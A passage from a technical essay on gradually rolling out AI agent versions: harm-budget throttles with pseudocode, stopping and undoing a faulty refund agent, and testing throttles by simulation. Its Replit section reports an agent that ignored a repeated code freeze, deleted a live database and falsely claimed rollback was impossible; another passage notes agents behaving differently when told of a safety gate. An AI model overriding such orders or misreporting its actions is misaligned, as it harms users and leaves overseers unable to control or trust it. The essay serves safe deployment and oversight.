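  prior[c]       Gamma shape and rate for harms of class c per run
  budget[k]      total harm points allowed up to review k
  tolerance[k]   accepted chance of exceeding budget[k]
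  max_share[k]   highest share allowed after review k
  arrived(age)   fraction of harm reports that arrive by that age
  gap            days between reviews
  N              expected runs of the whole service per day

ROOM(k)
  seen   = sum of arrived(age) over all candidate runs
  unseen = sum of (1 - arrived(age)) over all candidate runs
  spent  = sum of weight[c] over all reported harms
  for each class c:
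      shape = prior shape + reported harms of class c
      rate  = prior rate + seen
  cap    = largest u for which
           Pr(points from u runs <= budget[k] - spent)
               >= 1 - tolerance[k]
           (0 if no such u exists)
  return cap - unseen

AT EACH REVIEW k = 1, 2, 3, ...
  quota  = max(0, ROOM(k))
  target = min(quota / (N * gap), max_share[k])
  if target < share:
      share = target                          DECREASE
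  else if target > share
          and the cooldown is over
          and no person has ordered a hold:
      share = target                          INCREASE
  else:
      keep share                              HOLD

EVERY MINUTE BETWEEN REVIEWS
  if a hard-stop event occurs
     or the sequential test raises an alarm
     or the monitoring data stop arriving
     or an authorised person orders a stop:
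      share = 0                               HARD STOP
      end the rollout
  quota  = min(quota - newly started runs, ROOM(k))
  target = max(0, quota) / (N * days to next review)
  if target < share:
      share = target                          DECREASE
      start the cooldown

HUMAN OVERRIDE
  an authorised person can lower, hold or stop at any time
  raising the share above target requires:
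      a larger budget or tolerance,
      approval from the budget's owner,
      a written reason in the log
```

With one severity class of weight 1, the cap is the one in the earlier table. With several classes, the program can find the cap by simulation, drawing a rate for each class from its Gamma distribution and adding up the points. A wrong refund might count for one point and a refund to a stranger's account for five. An event that deserves more points than the whole budget should trigger a hard stop instead. Some dose-finding designs also score side effects by type and severity, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that doctors and statisticians need a lot of time to agree on the weights.

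The program has to count harm per run, not per action. *G-CARB* (2026), which sets harm limits for agents, proves that the rate per action can stay within its limit while far too many runs do harm. If every run takes 100 actions and only the last is harmful, every run does harm but the rate per action is only 1%. The total in the paper's ledger never falls, because the ledger records whether harm happened, not whether someone later repaired it. The refund operator should also keep counting harm that has been repaired, or a team could keep a bad candidate running by quickly repairing its mistakes.

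The sequential test is still needed because the budget limits harm but doesn't show whether the candidate is worse than the incumbent. The throttle may also be so slow that the test takes weeks to finish. But it limits the harm from the bad refund agent well. At the 5% tolerance, the agent's first 308 runs include 1.5 harmful ones on average. The next cap is 784 runs if no harmful runs are reported, 365 if one is and 189 if two are. After four days, the agent has handled about 660 runs on average and done harm in three or four, compared with 16 harmful runs for the 1% canary before its withdrawal.

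A cancer trial that Yin and colleagues reconstructed shows why written reasons for overrides matter. Its rule required two patients to complete nine weeks at the lower dose before anyone received a higher one. Only one had done so when the fifth patient joined, yet the fifth patient received the higher dose. The published account doesn't explain why. Yin and colleagues also found that only five of the 61 trials with this type of design reported enough detail for others to reproduce the final analysis. A throttle's log should therefore record each change of share along with the priors, weights, report times and caps behind it.

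### Oscillation

Late reports can make a throttle swing between two shares. Suppose the refund agent has a fault that appears only above 5% of traffic, and a throttle sets the share from the latest reports alone. At a 10% share, the candidate handles 20,000 runs before the first reports arrive, and about 100 of those runs are harmful. The throttle then cuts the share to 1% and the fault disappears. Two days later the reports are clean, so the throttle raises the share to 10% again and the candidate does harm in another 100 runs.

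The harm budget ends this cycle, because clean reports don't restore points that the candidate has already used. The cooldown in the loop also helps, and it should last until every run that started before the cut has had time to produce a report. Otherwise the throttle could raise the share based on reports from an easier period. A gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering also prevents small swings. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a design that, for a target side-effect rate of 20%, raises the dose at an observed rate of up to 15.7%, lowers it above 23.8% and leaves it unchanged in between.

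*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with cooldowns for prediction models whose labels arrive late. The controller calculates an upper limit on the current error rate from a small sample of labels. If that limit is too high, it hands cases to a fallback and moves on to rollback or retraining. In tests on image data and a synthetic stream, it had almost no safety violations. Its cooldown also delays rollback, which is reasonable when rollback is costly and the fallback is already active. For an agent that moves money, a cooldown should delay only increases in exposure.

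### Harm that appears only at scale

The budget stops repeated swings, but it can't prevent the first burst of harm at a new share. In the growth table, the candidate has 8,163 clean runs by the end of day eight, so the throttle allows 12,914 more over the next two days, at a 6.5% share. If the fault begins at a 5% share, about 65 of those runs do harm before the reports come in, which is 13 times the budget. The calculation fails because it uses clean runs at a 2.5% share to predict harm at 6.5%. The same weakness raised the ruin rate to 18% in the simulations by Li and colleagues.

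The operator can reduce this risk by discarding earlier evidence whenever the share enters a new range. The cap then returns to 308 unreported runs. At a 6.5% share, the candidate handles that many in a little over an hour, so the operator can run it at the new share for an hour, return to the old share and wait two days for the reports. This short burst reveals an overloaded payment system while causing one or two harmful runs. It won't reveal fraud that spreads over weeks or a database that fills up slowly, so the first full stage at a new share remains risky. The ledger should also include any rise in the incumbent's rate of harm, because both versions use the same payment system.

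Testing each run separately doesn't solve the problem either. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an operator can learn about a proposed change from existing logs. When agents share memory, budgets or tools, tests of a single agent give only upper and lower limits on their joint risk. To determine that risk, the operator needs new runs that start from the saved shared state. In the paper's sandbox experiments, runs that began with a clean workspace mispredicted results in a shared one. Telling the agent about a new safety gate also made the predictions wrong, so the operator shouldn't tell the candidate agent which rollout stage it has reached.

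### A wrong prior

The 95% probability is an average over the prior distribution of harm rates, so the probability for a particular candidate depends on its true rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, the first 308 runs have only a 0.5% chance of more than five harms. That chance rises to 9% at a true rate of 1% and 58% at 2%. At 5%, the candidate would almost certainly exceed the budget, with about 15 harmful runs before the first report.

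*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which tool calls an agent may execute directly, includes a ledger with a similar condition. The ledger blocks direct execution when the estimated harm would exceed a budget. This keeps the expected harm of directly executed calls within the budget only if each estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm at that step, so estimates that are right only on average are not enough.

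A cautious operator should therefore start with a pessimistic prior, because its effect on the cap shrinks quickly as clean reports arrive. With a Gamma rate of 20 instead of 200, the expected rate of harm is 5% and the opening cap is only 30 runs. After 1,000 clean reports, the cap is 1,575, which is 15% below the 1,853 allowed under the more optimistic prior. The prior matters most at the start, and a few days of reports largely replace it. A detector that misses harm does more lasting damage, because it makes the reports look cleaner than they should and the error grows with the data.

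### Resubmitted candidates

A team whose candidate fails can change a few words in its prompt and submit it again. If each submission starts with a fresh budget of five harms, ten submissions can do harm in 50 runs without any of them exceeding its limit. One of them may also pass by luck. The test in the earlier cost model passes about one in ten bad candidates after 2,500 runs, so if a team submits ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

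To prevent this, the team must set the budget and the tolerance per agent and per period, such as a quarter, rather than per candidate. Lonkar applies this principle to the error allowance of offline tests. All candidates share one numbered sequence, and the allowance shrinks with the square of the candidate's number. The numbering can't restart after a rejection, a rollback or a change in how the team generates proposals. Later candidates therefore need more evidence. In Lonkar's planning example, the tenth test takes almost twice as many tasks as the first.

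The endless schedule of Li and colleagues would do the same for the throttle. It would divide a 5% risk among the quarter's candidates, leaving 3.1% for the first and 0.03% for the tenth. If each candidate used its whole tolerance in a single decision, the opening cap would be 254 runs for the first and 70 for the tenth. The schedule also slows down a team with ten good, unrelated ideas. An operator who expects exactly ten candidates can instead divide the tolerance equally, but then has to refuse an eleventh until the next quarter.

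## Stopping the candidate and undoing what it did

Setting the canary share to zero keeps new customers away from a bad candidate. But the candidate may still be in the middle of dozens of tasks, with emails waiting in a queue and wrong refunds already paid. To stop it fully, the operator has to block new runs, deal with runs in progress, revoke the candidate's permissions, and clear its queued actions and its notes in memory. The operator then has to find and repair what the candidate has already done.

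### Blocking new runs

arc42, a reference on the quality of ordinary software, suggests practising the rollback and checking that traffic returns to the old version within a set time, such as 60 seconds. For an agent, the block also has to cover retries and scheduled runs, which may not pass through the router that handles new customers.

The program that controls the canary can fail too. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICAN-DEPLOY* on a simulated robot arm by causing an error in the code that supplies the canary's metrics. Without a safeguard, the new version stayed active in all 50 trials although the canary had ended. When the control program restored the old version before reporting the error, the rollback succeeded in all 50 trials. That safeguard works only while the control program is running, so it wouldn't help if the machine lost power. The refund agent's operator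 could instead give the candidate a permit that expires after five minutes unless the throttle renews it.

Rollback can also fail even when the controls work. In simulated robot upgrades, *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that rollback restored a safe working state in about 80% of attempts after disturbances such as sensor noise. The paper estimates, from existing logs rather than a repeat of the experiment, that this would have fallen to 58% without a check before release that each new version could be rolled back. A refund agent is simpler to switch back than a robot, but the operator should still test the rollback for each candidate. Lonkar lists what rollback may require, including the old configuration, the matching tool versions, the routing settings and any steps needed to convert the memory back to its old format.

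### Runs in progress

Running two versions side by side, as in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), prevents an update from breaking long tasks. After an alarm, it also lets a bad candidate continue every task it has started, though ending those tasks immediately can be worse.

A refund agent might cancel an order and then return the money. If the operator ends the run between these two actions, the customer has neither the goods nor the refund. At a 10% share, with runs that last ten minutes, the candidate has about 69 runs in progress at any moment. If a tenth of them are between the cancellation and the refund, ending them all harms about seven customers. The bad candidate does harm in 0.5% of runs, so letting all 69 finish would harm 0.35 customers on average.

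If the candidate is leaking bank details or its fault affects most runs, the system has to stop each run before its next mutating action. For ordinary faults, the operator can let a run finish any group of actions that belong together and end it at the next safe point. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this principle to whole tasks. If an agent doesn't complete a task, the system rolls back or compensates for the task's effects so far.

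The incumbent can also take over from the candidate. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a similar problem, where a user changes their instructions while an agent is working. The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't simply be reversed. It keeps the work before that action, repairs what it can of the rest and plans again from there. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as after a full restart, with less than a tenth of the wasted steps.

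This method examines only actions that changed something, so it needs an adjustment when the candidate is faulty. A wrong refund may begin with a lookup of the wrong charge, and the method would miss that lookup because it changed nothing. An incumbent that takes over a refund should therefore repeat the lookups, or it may complete the candidate's mistake.

### Permissions, queues and memory

The candidate needs its own credentials for the payment system so that the operator can revoke them without also blocking the incumbent. If the candidate is still finishing some runs, the operator can limit it to the actions those runs need, then revoke all its permissions when the last run ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that restoring an agent's saved state can bring back authority the agent has already used up. The operator should therefore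 record revoked permissions somewhere that a restore doesn't overwrite.

As soon as the alarm goes off, the operator can also put on hold any actions that the candidate has requested but other systems haven't yet carried out, such as scheduled emails and refunds waiting for a nightly payment batch. These actions are much easier to cancel than to repair. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) describes a system that holds external actions for every task in a staging area and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. This can't cover every action, because an agent sometimes needs a real reply, such as a booking number, before it can continue.

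The candidate's notes can still cause harm after the candidate is removed. If it wrote that a certain shop's customers don't need receipts, the incumbent may read this and pay invalid claims. Restoring the whole memory to its state before the canary would delete the note, but also everything the incumbent has learned since. It is better to label each note with the version that wrote it, hide the candidate's notes from the incumbent and keep them as evidence.

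Such labels are easy to get wrong. In a comparison system that Qin, Boukhers and colleagues built, the robot's identity code changed twice during each canary, so staff would have had to work out which of three codes applied to each memory entry. Their own design keeps one code throughout, which simplifies safety certification. But an operator can't tell from that code alone which version wrote an entry, so removing the candidate's notes also requires a version label.

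### Which actions can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the operator must be able to write it back without help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the changed state. Actions that fail one of these conditions may still be repairable at a cost.

| Class | Examples | What repair involves |
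|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Granting store credit that the customer hasn't spent; editing a private file that has a saved copy | The operator restores the earlier state |
| Repairable at a cost | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee; emailing a wrong delivery date; refunding the wrong charge to a customer who will return the money | A further action, often with a fee, a delay or help from others |
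| Irreversible | Sending bank details to a stranger; deleting the only copy of a file; paying a fraudster who has withdrawn the money | The operator can apologise or pay damages, but can't restore what was lost |

Whether an action counts as repairable or irreversible can depend on its content. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as repairable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any message meant for an outsider as irreversible, because the recipient may already have read it. Zhai and colleagues' view is more useful when an email gave a wrong delivery date, but only Waghmare and Sufi's is right when it contained bank details.

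Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible. These ratings are a draft and may be too optimistic. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 new ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

Improving the model reduces mistakes but doesn't make them easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues point out that no planner can unsend a delivered email, and recommend changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

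### Snapshots and compensating actions

A snapshot is a saved copy of files or records at one moment. Restoring it removes the candidate's changes along with everyone else's later work. In eight cases, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file and then added a legitimate edit. Restoring the original file erased the legitimate edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

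They found a worse problem in Git, a system that tracks changes to code. The documented undo command reverses the latest change, no matter who made it. When a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved one, the command removed the colleague's change from the current history and left the agent's in place.

Restoring the refund agent's whole database after a 1% canary would erase about three days of work, including some 311,000 incumbent runs, to undo about 16 harmful ones. It wouldn't recover any money. The restored records would show refunded customers as still waiting, so the incumbent might pay them again. Restoring a snapshot works much better when the candidate had its own separate records.

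If the candidate changed shared records, the operator needs compensating actions that repair one mistake at a time. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that use them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and, if the task fails, runs them in reverse order. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, which a separate agent undoes. Reverse order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the candidate cancelled an order and then refunded it, the operator should recover the money before reinstating the order, or the customer may receive free goods.

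*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating actions and their inputs, which the model may invent. The developers of the refund agent can avoid this by writing a fixed repair for each tool when they add it. The repair should also check that nobody has changed the record since the agent did. In database tests by Waghmare and Sufi, a repair with this check restored the old value if the row was unchanged and did nothing if someone had edited it.

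A compensating action is also a mutating action and can do harm. If the operator recalled every refund the candidate made, thousands of customers could lose money they were owed, so staff have to find the wrong refunds before recalling any. Reviewing all 3,140 runs of the 1% canary at three minutes each would take 157 hours. If refunds have a recall deadline, staff should start with the oldest.

This search depends on the logs, which must record the agent's version, the run, the time, the old and new values, and the records the agent relied on for each write. If staff later find that a record was wrong, they can follow these links to every action based on it. *Always-On Agents* recommends such links, but found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed. The logs should also list repairs, so that nobody recalls the same payment twice.

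### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. No canary was involved, but the case shows how recovery can nearly fail even when a backup exists. By its own account, SaaStr spent nine days building an app with the agent, which writes and changes software on request. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr hadn't realised that the app used the same database for development and live data.

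SaaStr had ordered a freeze on code changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the database. An operator who stops a candidate only by telling it to stop risks the same outcome.

After the deletion, the agent told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that rollback was impossible, but Lemkin posted on July 18 that it had worked. Replit's spokesperson later told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*) that saved checkpoints had made the recovery possible and that the agent had hallucinated its claim. Fortune (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that, in hindsight, he would have challenged it.

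The false claim could have caused more lasting damage than the deletion. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, said they typically kept up to seven days of history. If Lemkin had believed the agent for longer than that, the data might have been lost for good. Staff should therefore follow tested instructions for restoring data rather than ask the agent that deleted it.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, adding a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, and giving the agent access to the company's documentation. Separating the databases was probably the most important change, because it works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions or is wrong about the backup system.

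Somebody using Replit could still easily restore the wrong thing. According to its current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the live database. Restoring the live database is a separate step that replaces all its current data. After restoring it to a chosen moment, the user can go back further but not forward again.

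### How a recovery deadline changes the best share

Live databases on Replit have a seven-day recovery window by default. With a window like this, a very small canary share can be a bad choice, because the earliest mistakes may become permanent before the operator discovers them.

Let D be the recovery deadline, the time after an action during which the operator can still repair it. In the earlier model, the candidate's traffic ends after T days, so the harm from the first T − D days is beyond repair. The average number of such harmful runs is

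p1 × fN × (T − D) = p1 × [n* − fN(D − L − R)]

or zero if this is negative. At a 0.1% share, the refund agent's operator stops the bad candidate after about 13.4 days. With a seven-day deadline, the harm from the first 6.4 days is permanent, which is about three harmful runs out of seven. At a 1% share, the operator stops the candidate after about 3.1 days. More people are affected at first, with about 16 harmful runs, but the operator can still repair all of them.

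| Canary share | All harmful runs | Beyond repair, 28-day deadline | Beyond repair, 7-day deadline | Beyond repair, 1-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.23% | 8 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 1% | 16 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 10% | 106 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

With a seven-day deadline, the 1% share is better than the 0.1% share if a permanent harm is more than about four times as bad as a repaired one. A share of 0.23% is better than either on average, because it brings detection just within the deadline, but it leaves no margin for bad luck. For a 90% chance of detecting the candidate in time, the operator needs 2,500 runs in the five days that remain after subtracting L and R, which requires a share of 0.5%. The operator should also subtract the time that repairs take.

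The advice reverses when the deadline is shorter than L and R combined. If the operator has only one day to repair a mistake but needs two days to learn of it and respond, a larger share can't speed up detection enough to meet the deadline, and it adds to the permanent harm. The operator then has to speed up the reports, have staff approve the action, or extend the deadline.

Extending the deadline is often the easiest of these. Replit's higher-priced plans offer a 28-day window, which would cover even the 0.1% canary but requires storing more history. An operator can't extend a bank's deadline for recalling a payment, but it can hold each refund for a day or two before sending it.

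### Who may stop a rollout

An automatic stop saves the time it takes to reach a person. If an alarm goes off at night at a 10% share and nobody responds for eight hours, the candidate handles another 3,300 runs. At the earlier cost of $100 per extra harmful run, a bad candidate does about $1,330 of extra harm in that time.

Under the earlier assumptions, one candidate in ten is bad, and the test catches about 90% of bad candidates and raises a false alarm for 1% of good ones, so about 91% of alarms are correct. If pausing a good candidate for a day costs $400, false stops cost an expected $36 or so per alarm. Waiting eight hours for a person has an expected cost of about $1,210 at a 10% share and $121 at a 1% share, so the automatic pause is cheaper in both cases.

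If every stop meant restarting a five-day canary, the expected cost of false stops would rise to about $180 per alarm, and at a 1% share it would be cheaper to wait for a person. The system should therefore pause the candidate, keep its evidence and allow it to resume. Qin, Luan and colleagues similarly distinguish a hard rollback, which removes a version from use immediately, from a soft demotion, which takes it out of live work but keeps it available for further tests.

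Frequent false stops may also lead staff to ignore alarms or weaken the test. An operator who sees many false stops should check the detector for faults before raising the threshold.

Automation suits the parts of a stop that are easy to reverse, such as blocking new runs and holding the queue. A person should normally decide whether to end runs halfway, recall payments or restore a database, because a mistake there can harm customers whom the candidate served correctly. But in an emergency such as a confirmed leak, the system has to cut off the candidate's access without waiting for a person.

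Lonkar recommends that the risk of a change determine who has the authority to roll it back. That is sensible for repairs, but more people should be able to pause the candidate. Support staff often hear of harm first, so they should be able to pause it without asking the team that built it. A wrong decision to restart exposes more customers, so somebody outside that team should approve a restart, after checking what caused the alarm and whether the candidate's earlier mistakes have been repaired.

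## How to test a throttle

The budgeted throttle has never controlled a live agent, so an operator would have to test it before relying on it. The operator can do most of the testing on simulated or past rollouts without harming anyone.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| False stops | Good candidates that the throttle stops, or still hasn't fully released after 90 days |
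| Missed bad candidates | Bad candidates that reach full traffic |
| Detection time | Days from a bad candidate's first run to the alarm |
| Exposure | Runs a bad candidate handles before withdrawal, and the number of different customers in them |
| Unrepaired harm | Harmful runs that staff can't repair before the recovery deadline |
| Budget overruns | Rollouts in which total harm exceeds the harm budget |
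| Time to full release | Days until a good candidate serves everyone |

Average detection time can be misleading on its own because it excludes the bad candidates a rule misses. Suppose one rule catches every bad candidate after four days on average, while another catches the more obvious half after one day and misses the rest. The second rule has the shorter average detection time. The operator should therefore report the number of misses alongside detection time.

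Overruns are hard to count in live traffic. If the detector misses 40% of harmful runs, the ledger will show five when there were about eight. A simulation records the true number, but in a live rollout the operator has to wait for payment disputes and audits to reveal the rest.

### Comparing rules at an equal rate of false stops

A throttle can seem to detect harm quickly just because it stops candidates on weak evidence. If the operator of the refund agent accepts a false-alarm probability of 10% instead of 1%, n* falls from about 1,140 runs to about 570. At a 1% share, a bad candidate's exposure then falls from 3,140 runs to about 2,570. A fixed schedule with the same looser threshold would also reduce exposure, so this reduction can't be attributed to the throttle.

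To compare rules fairly, the operator first adjusts each one until it stops the same fraction of good candidates, say 1%, and then compares the harm done by bad candidates. The adjustment and the final measurement need separate rollouts, or the rules will look better than they are.

A throttle should be compared with the best fixed schedule that releases good candidates in about the same time. A throttle that takes two weeks to release a good candidate will expose fewer people to a bad one than a four-day schedule, but a two-week schedule might do just as well. If the throttle does no better than that schedule, the operator should use the schedule, which is easier to understand and has fewer parts that can fail.

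### Identical versions in both groups

The easiest test compares the incumbent with itself. The operator takes a month of past incumbent runs, labels a random 1% of them as the candidate, and feeds the records to the throttle in the order the reports arrived. Any alarm is false, because both groups come from the same agent. Repeating this with thousands of random splits gives the rate of false stops under realistic conditions, including busy days, clusters of related errors and late complaints.

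The splits also show how much runs normally vary. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* notes that the operator has to separate this variation from real regressions. But all the splits come from one month, so they can't show how the throttle would behave in a worse month.

The operator should then deploy two identical versions on live traffic. This can reveal faults that old records don't contain, such as a router that sends the candidate too many runs or a new server that times out more often. The test doesn't show whether the throttle would detect harm.

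### Candidates with known faults

To measure misses and detection times, the operator needs known bad candidates. It can create them from the same records by marking an extra 0.4% of the supposed candidate's runs as harmful and delivering the reports after a realistic delay. Some of the faults should be hard to detect, because a test with only obvious faults can overstate how well the checks work. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues screened 42 simulated robot upgrades, of which 24 were faulty. The checks blocked all 18 clear faults and accepted all 18 harmless upgrades, but they also let through all six upgrades whose faults were close to the threshold, so later stages had to catch them.

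For the refund agent, the operator should therefore include some candidates that do harm in 0.2% of runs as well as some that do harm in 0.5%. Lonkar also recommends including a candidate that changes the agent's writing style but not its success rate, to see whether the change misleads the evaluator. This test is essential if the throttle relies on an AI judge.

The operator can also rehearse a stop on live traffic without harming anyone. It labels a copy of the incumbent as the candidate and sends invented harm reports to the throttle until the alarm goes off. This measures the response time, R, and shows whether the queue and permissions work as planned. The operator needs to mark the invented reports clearly so that staff don't recall genuine refunds.

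These tests can show how the throttle responds to faults the operator thought of, but not how common such faults are among real candidates.

### Replay with simulated tools

A replay runs the candidate on past tasks in a sandbox, an environment cut off from live systems. *PRISM (2026)* describes a version for customer-service agents that submits scripted customer messages one at a time and answers each tool call with a prepared reply. This tests the logic of the prompt, but not whether the tools work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents (2026)* proposes reusing the tool outputs from real investigations and comparing the new model's observations, inferences and final verdict with the originals.

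Recorded outputs don't cover anything new the candidate does. If the incumbent looked up charge C1 and the candidate looks up C2, there is no recorded output for C2. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating customers and tools for agents at Nubank. The simulated customers respond to what the agent has just said, and the simulated tools give consistent outputs within a conversation. Scores in simulation correlated strongly with scores in production across four deployed versions of the card-delivery agent. However, four versions is a small sample, and the simulated tools couldn't reveal a fault in the real card system.

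A replay can't show how people or other systems would have reacted to different actions. As in a shadow run, the customer's recorded messages are replies to the incumbent, and a simulated customer's reply is a guess. A replay also can't show whether fraudsters would find a weakness, or whether additional calls would slow down the bank's systems.

The operator can at least measure how much error the sandbox adds. Williams and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so that any difference from the live rate of misbehaviour came from the test environment. They concluded that with a perfect environment, their largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The refund agent's operator can likewise replay the incumbent's runs in the sandbox. If harm occurs in 0.3% of the replays but only 0.1% of the live runs, the sandbox isn't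 yet accurate enough to evaluate a candidate.

A replay helps test a throttle mainly by providing realistic faults. It can show roughly how often the candidate fails and whether its failures cluster around certain shops or types of claim. The operator can then use those patterns in simulated rollouts.

### Letting the throttle recommend a share

Next, the throttle receives live data and recommends a share, but a person or a fixed schedule sets the actual share. During this shadow operation, unlike in a shadow run, the candidate pays real refunds, and only the throttle's decisions have no effect. The test can show whether reports reach the throttle in time, whether the throttle handles missing data, and how often staff would override it.

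This stage is worth adding after the sandbox. In robot simulations by Qin and colleagues, about 40% of the detected regressions appeared only when the new version ran alongside the old one on the same inputs. Unstable retrying never showed up in the sandbox. The simulations tested upgrades rather than a throttle, but a throttle also depends on timing that a sandbox may get wrong.

In shadow operation, the throttle's choices don't affect the data it receives, so an operator can use one real rollout to test many rules slower than the schedule, but not faster ones. If the throttle recommends 10% while the schedule stays at 1%, nobody learns what the other 9% would have shown. When the schedule gives the candidate 5% and the throttle would have chosen 1%, a program can pick one in five of the candidate's runs at random and give the throttle only those. This reconstructs the smaller canary, as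 long as the rate of harm doesn't depend on the share.

### A simulation of the refund agent

The following simulation compares a constant share, a fixed ladder and the budgeted throttle. The service handles 100,000 runs a day, and each customer makes one run. The incumbent does harm in 0.1% of runs.

| Candidate | Rate of harm |
|---|---|
| Good | 0.1% |
| Bad | 0.5% |
| Rarely harmful | 0.1%, plus one severe harm per 100,000 runs on average |
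| Late-failing | 0.1% for the first ten days, then 0.5% |

| Rule | How it sets the share |
|---|---|
| Constant 1% | Holds 1% until reports on 2.2 × n* runs have arrived, then releases fully |
| Fixed ladder | 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% for one day each, then full release |
| Budgeted throttle | Follows the loop given earlier, up to 50%, and releases fully when all reports from its first review period at 50% have arrived |

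The throttle starts with a Gamma prior of shape 1 and rate 200. It has ten reviews, each with a tolerance of 0.51%. Reviews are one label delay apart, or one day apart if the delay is shorter than a day. The total budget is five flagged runs at the first review and doubles at each later one, to allow for the harm that even a good candidate does at larger shares.

L and R together take one hour, two days or seven days, and the program treats all of this as label delay. The detector has three settings:

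- It flags every harmful run and no clean ones, so n* is about 1,140.
- It flags 60% of harmful runs and no clean ones, so n* is about 1,900.
- It flags 60% of harmful runs and 0.1% of clean ones, so n* is about 3,600.

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean runs would need a different budget, because even a good candidate would collect five flags in about 470 runs.

All three rules run Wald's test with that detector's flag rates. The alarm threshold starts at 4.61, and the reader then adjusts it and the throttle's budgets until every rule has the same rate of false stops. Severe harm always produces a report after the label delay, and that report stops the candidate. Harm counts as unrepaired if the candidate is withdrawn more than seven days after the harm occurs.

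```
FOR each candidate, rule, label delay and detector (108 combinations)
  FOR rollout = 1 to 10,000, with the same seeds for every rule
    EVERY HOUR until day 90
      runs   = Poisson(share * 100,000 / 24)
      harms  = Binomial(runs, current ordinary rate of harm)
      severe = Binomial(runs, severe rate)
      flags  = Binomial(harms, s) + Binomial(runs - harms, w)
      after the label delay, send these results to the rule
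      BEFORE FULL RELEASE
        if score >= threshold or a severe harm is reported:
            share = 0 for the rest of the rollout
        else:
            let the rule set the share
      AFTER FULL RELEASE
        keep share = 1 and count harm separately
    record every measure
```

The reader can check the program against the averages calculated earlier. With perfect reports and a two-day delay, a bad candidate should cause an average of about 16 harmful runs if it stays at 1% until the alarm, and roughly 137 on the ladder.

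The rarely harmful candidate will nearly always get through the first two rules. The ladder gives it 76,000 runs in four days, so it has a 53% chance of doing severe harm before full release. But if reports take two days to arrive, only 6,000 of those runs have been reported by then, and the chance of a report in time is about 6%. Under the constant 1% rule with perfect reports, the chance of a report in time is about 2.5%. Once released, this candidate does severe harm about once a day.

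Both rules also fail against the late-failing candidate when the delay is two days. Unless a false alarm has stopped it, the candidate already has all the traffic on day ten and then does harm in 500 runs a day. If the throttle is still raising the share at that point, it will do better only because it is slow. If the fault began on day 40, the throttle might well miss it too. The test should therefore repeat the simulation with several failure dates.

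Sadeghian and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested two ways of resuming work after a rollback. Their planned data never produced the situation in which the two methods were supposed to differ, so they built new data that did. One method clearly did better on the new data, but both would have failed if the change in the data had come 200 cases earlier. The researchers therefore treat the result as proof that the advantage can occur, not as an estimate of its size.

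The throttle needs the simulation because the share it sets depends on earlier results, so no simple formula gives its rates of false stops and overruns or its time to full release. To study faults that appear only at a large share, the program needs one more candidate, whose rate of harm rises when its share passes 5%.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose the true overrun rate is 5% and the reader wants to measure it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number of independent rollouts required is

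1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Comparing two rules takes more rollouts than measuring one. Each rule needs about 3,650 rollouts to measure the difference between two overrun rates near 5% with the same precision, if the two sets are independent. The 10,000 rollouts in the design above measure a 5% rate to within about 0.4 points and a 1% rate of false stops to within about 0.2 points. The 5,000 risk-of-ruin simulations that Li and colleagues ran in each setting measure a 5% rate to within about 0.6 points.

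If no overruns occur, the reader should still report an upper limit on their rate. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns under the calibrated rule and found no harmful acceptances, which gives an upper limit of about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Lonkar also published the random seed so others can repeat the calculation.

Live rollouts can't provide this precision. A team that releases one candidate a week would need 35 years to complete 1,825 rollouts. After 20 live rollouts without an overrun, it could rule out only overrun rates above about 14%.

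More rollouts reduce random error but don't correct a wrong model of the agent. The rollouts also have to be independent. Sadeghian and colleagues repeated each test of a canary policy with 30 random seeds, but the seeds changed only which cases went to the new model. Twelve of their 13 data streams also came from just five original datasets. The repetitions therefore measure the effect of random routing, but are little evidence of how the results would vary on new data.

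### Canary settings for prediction models

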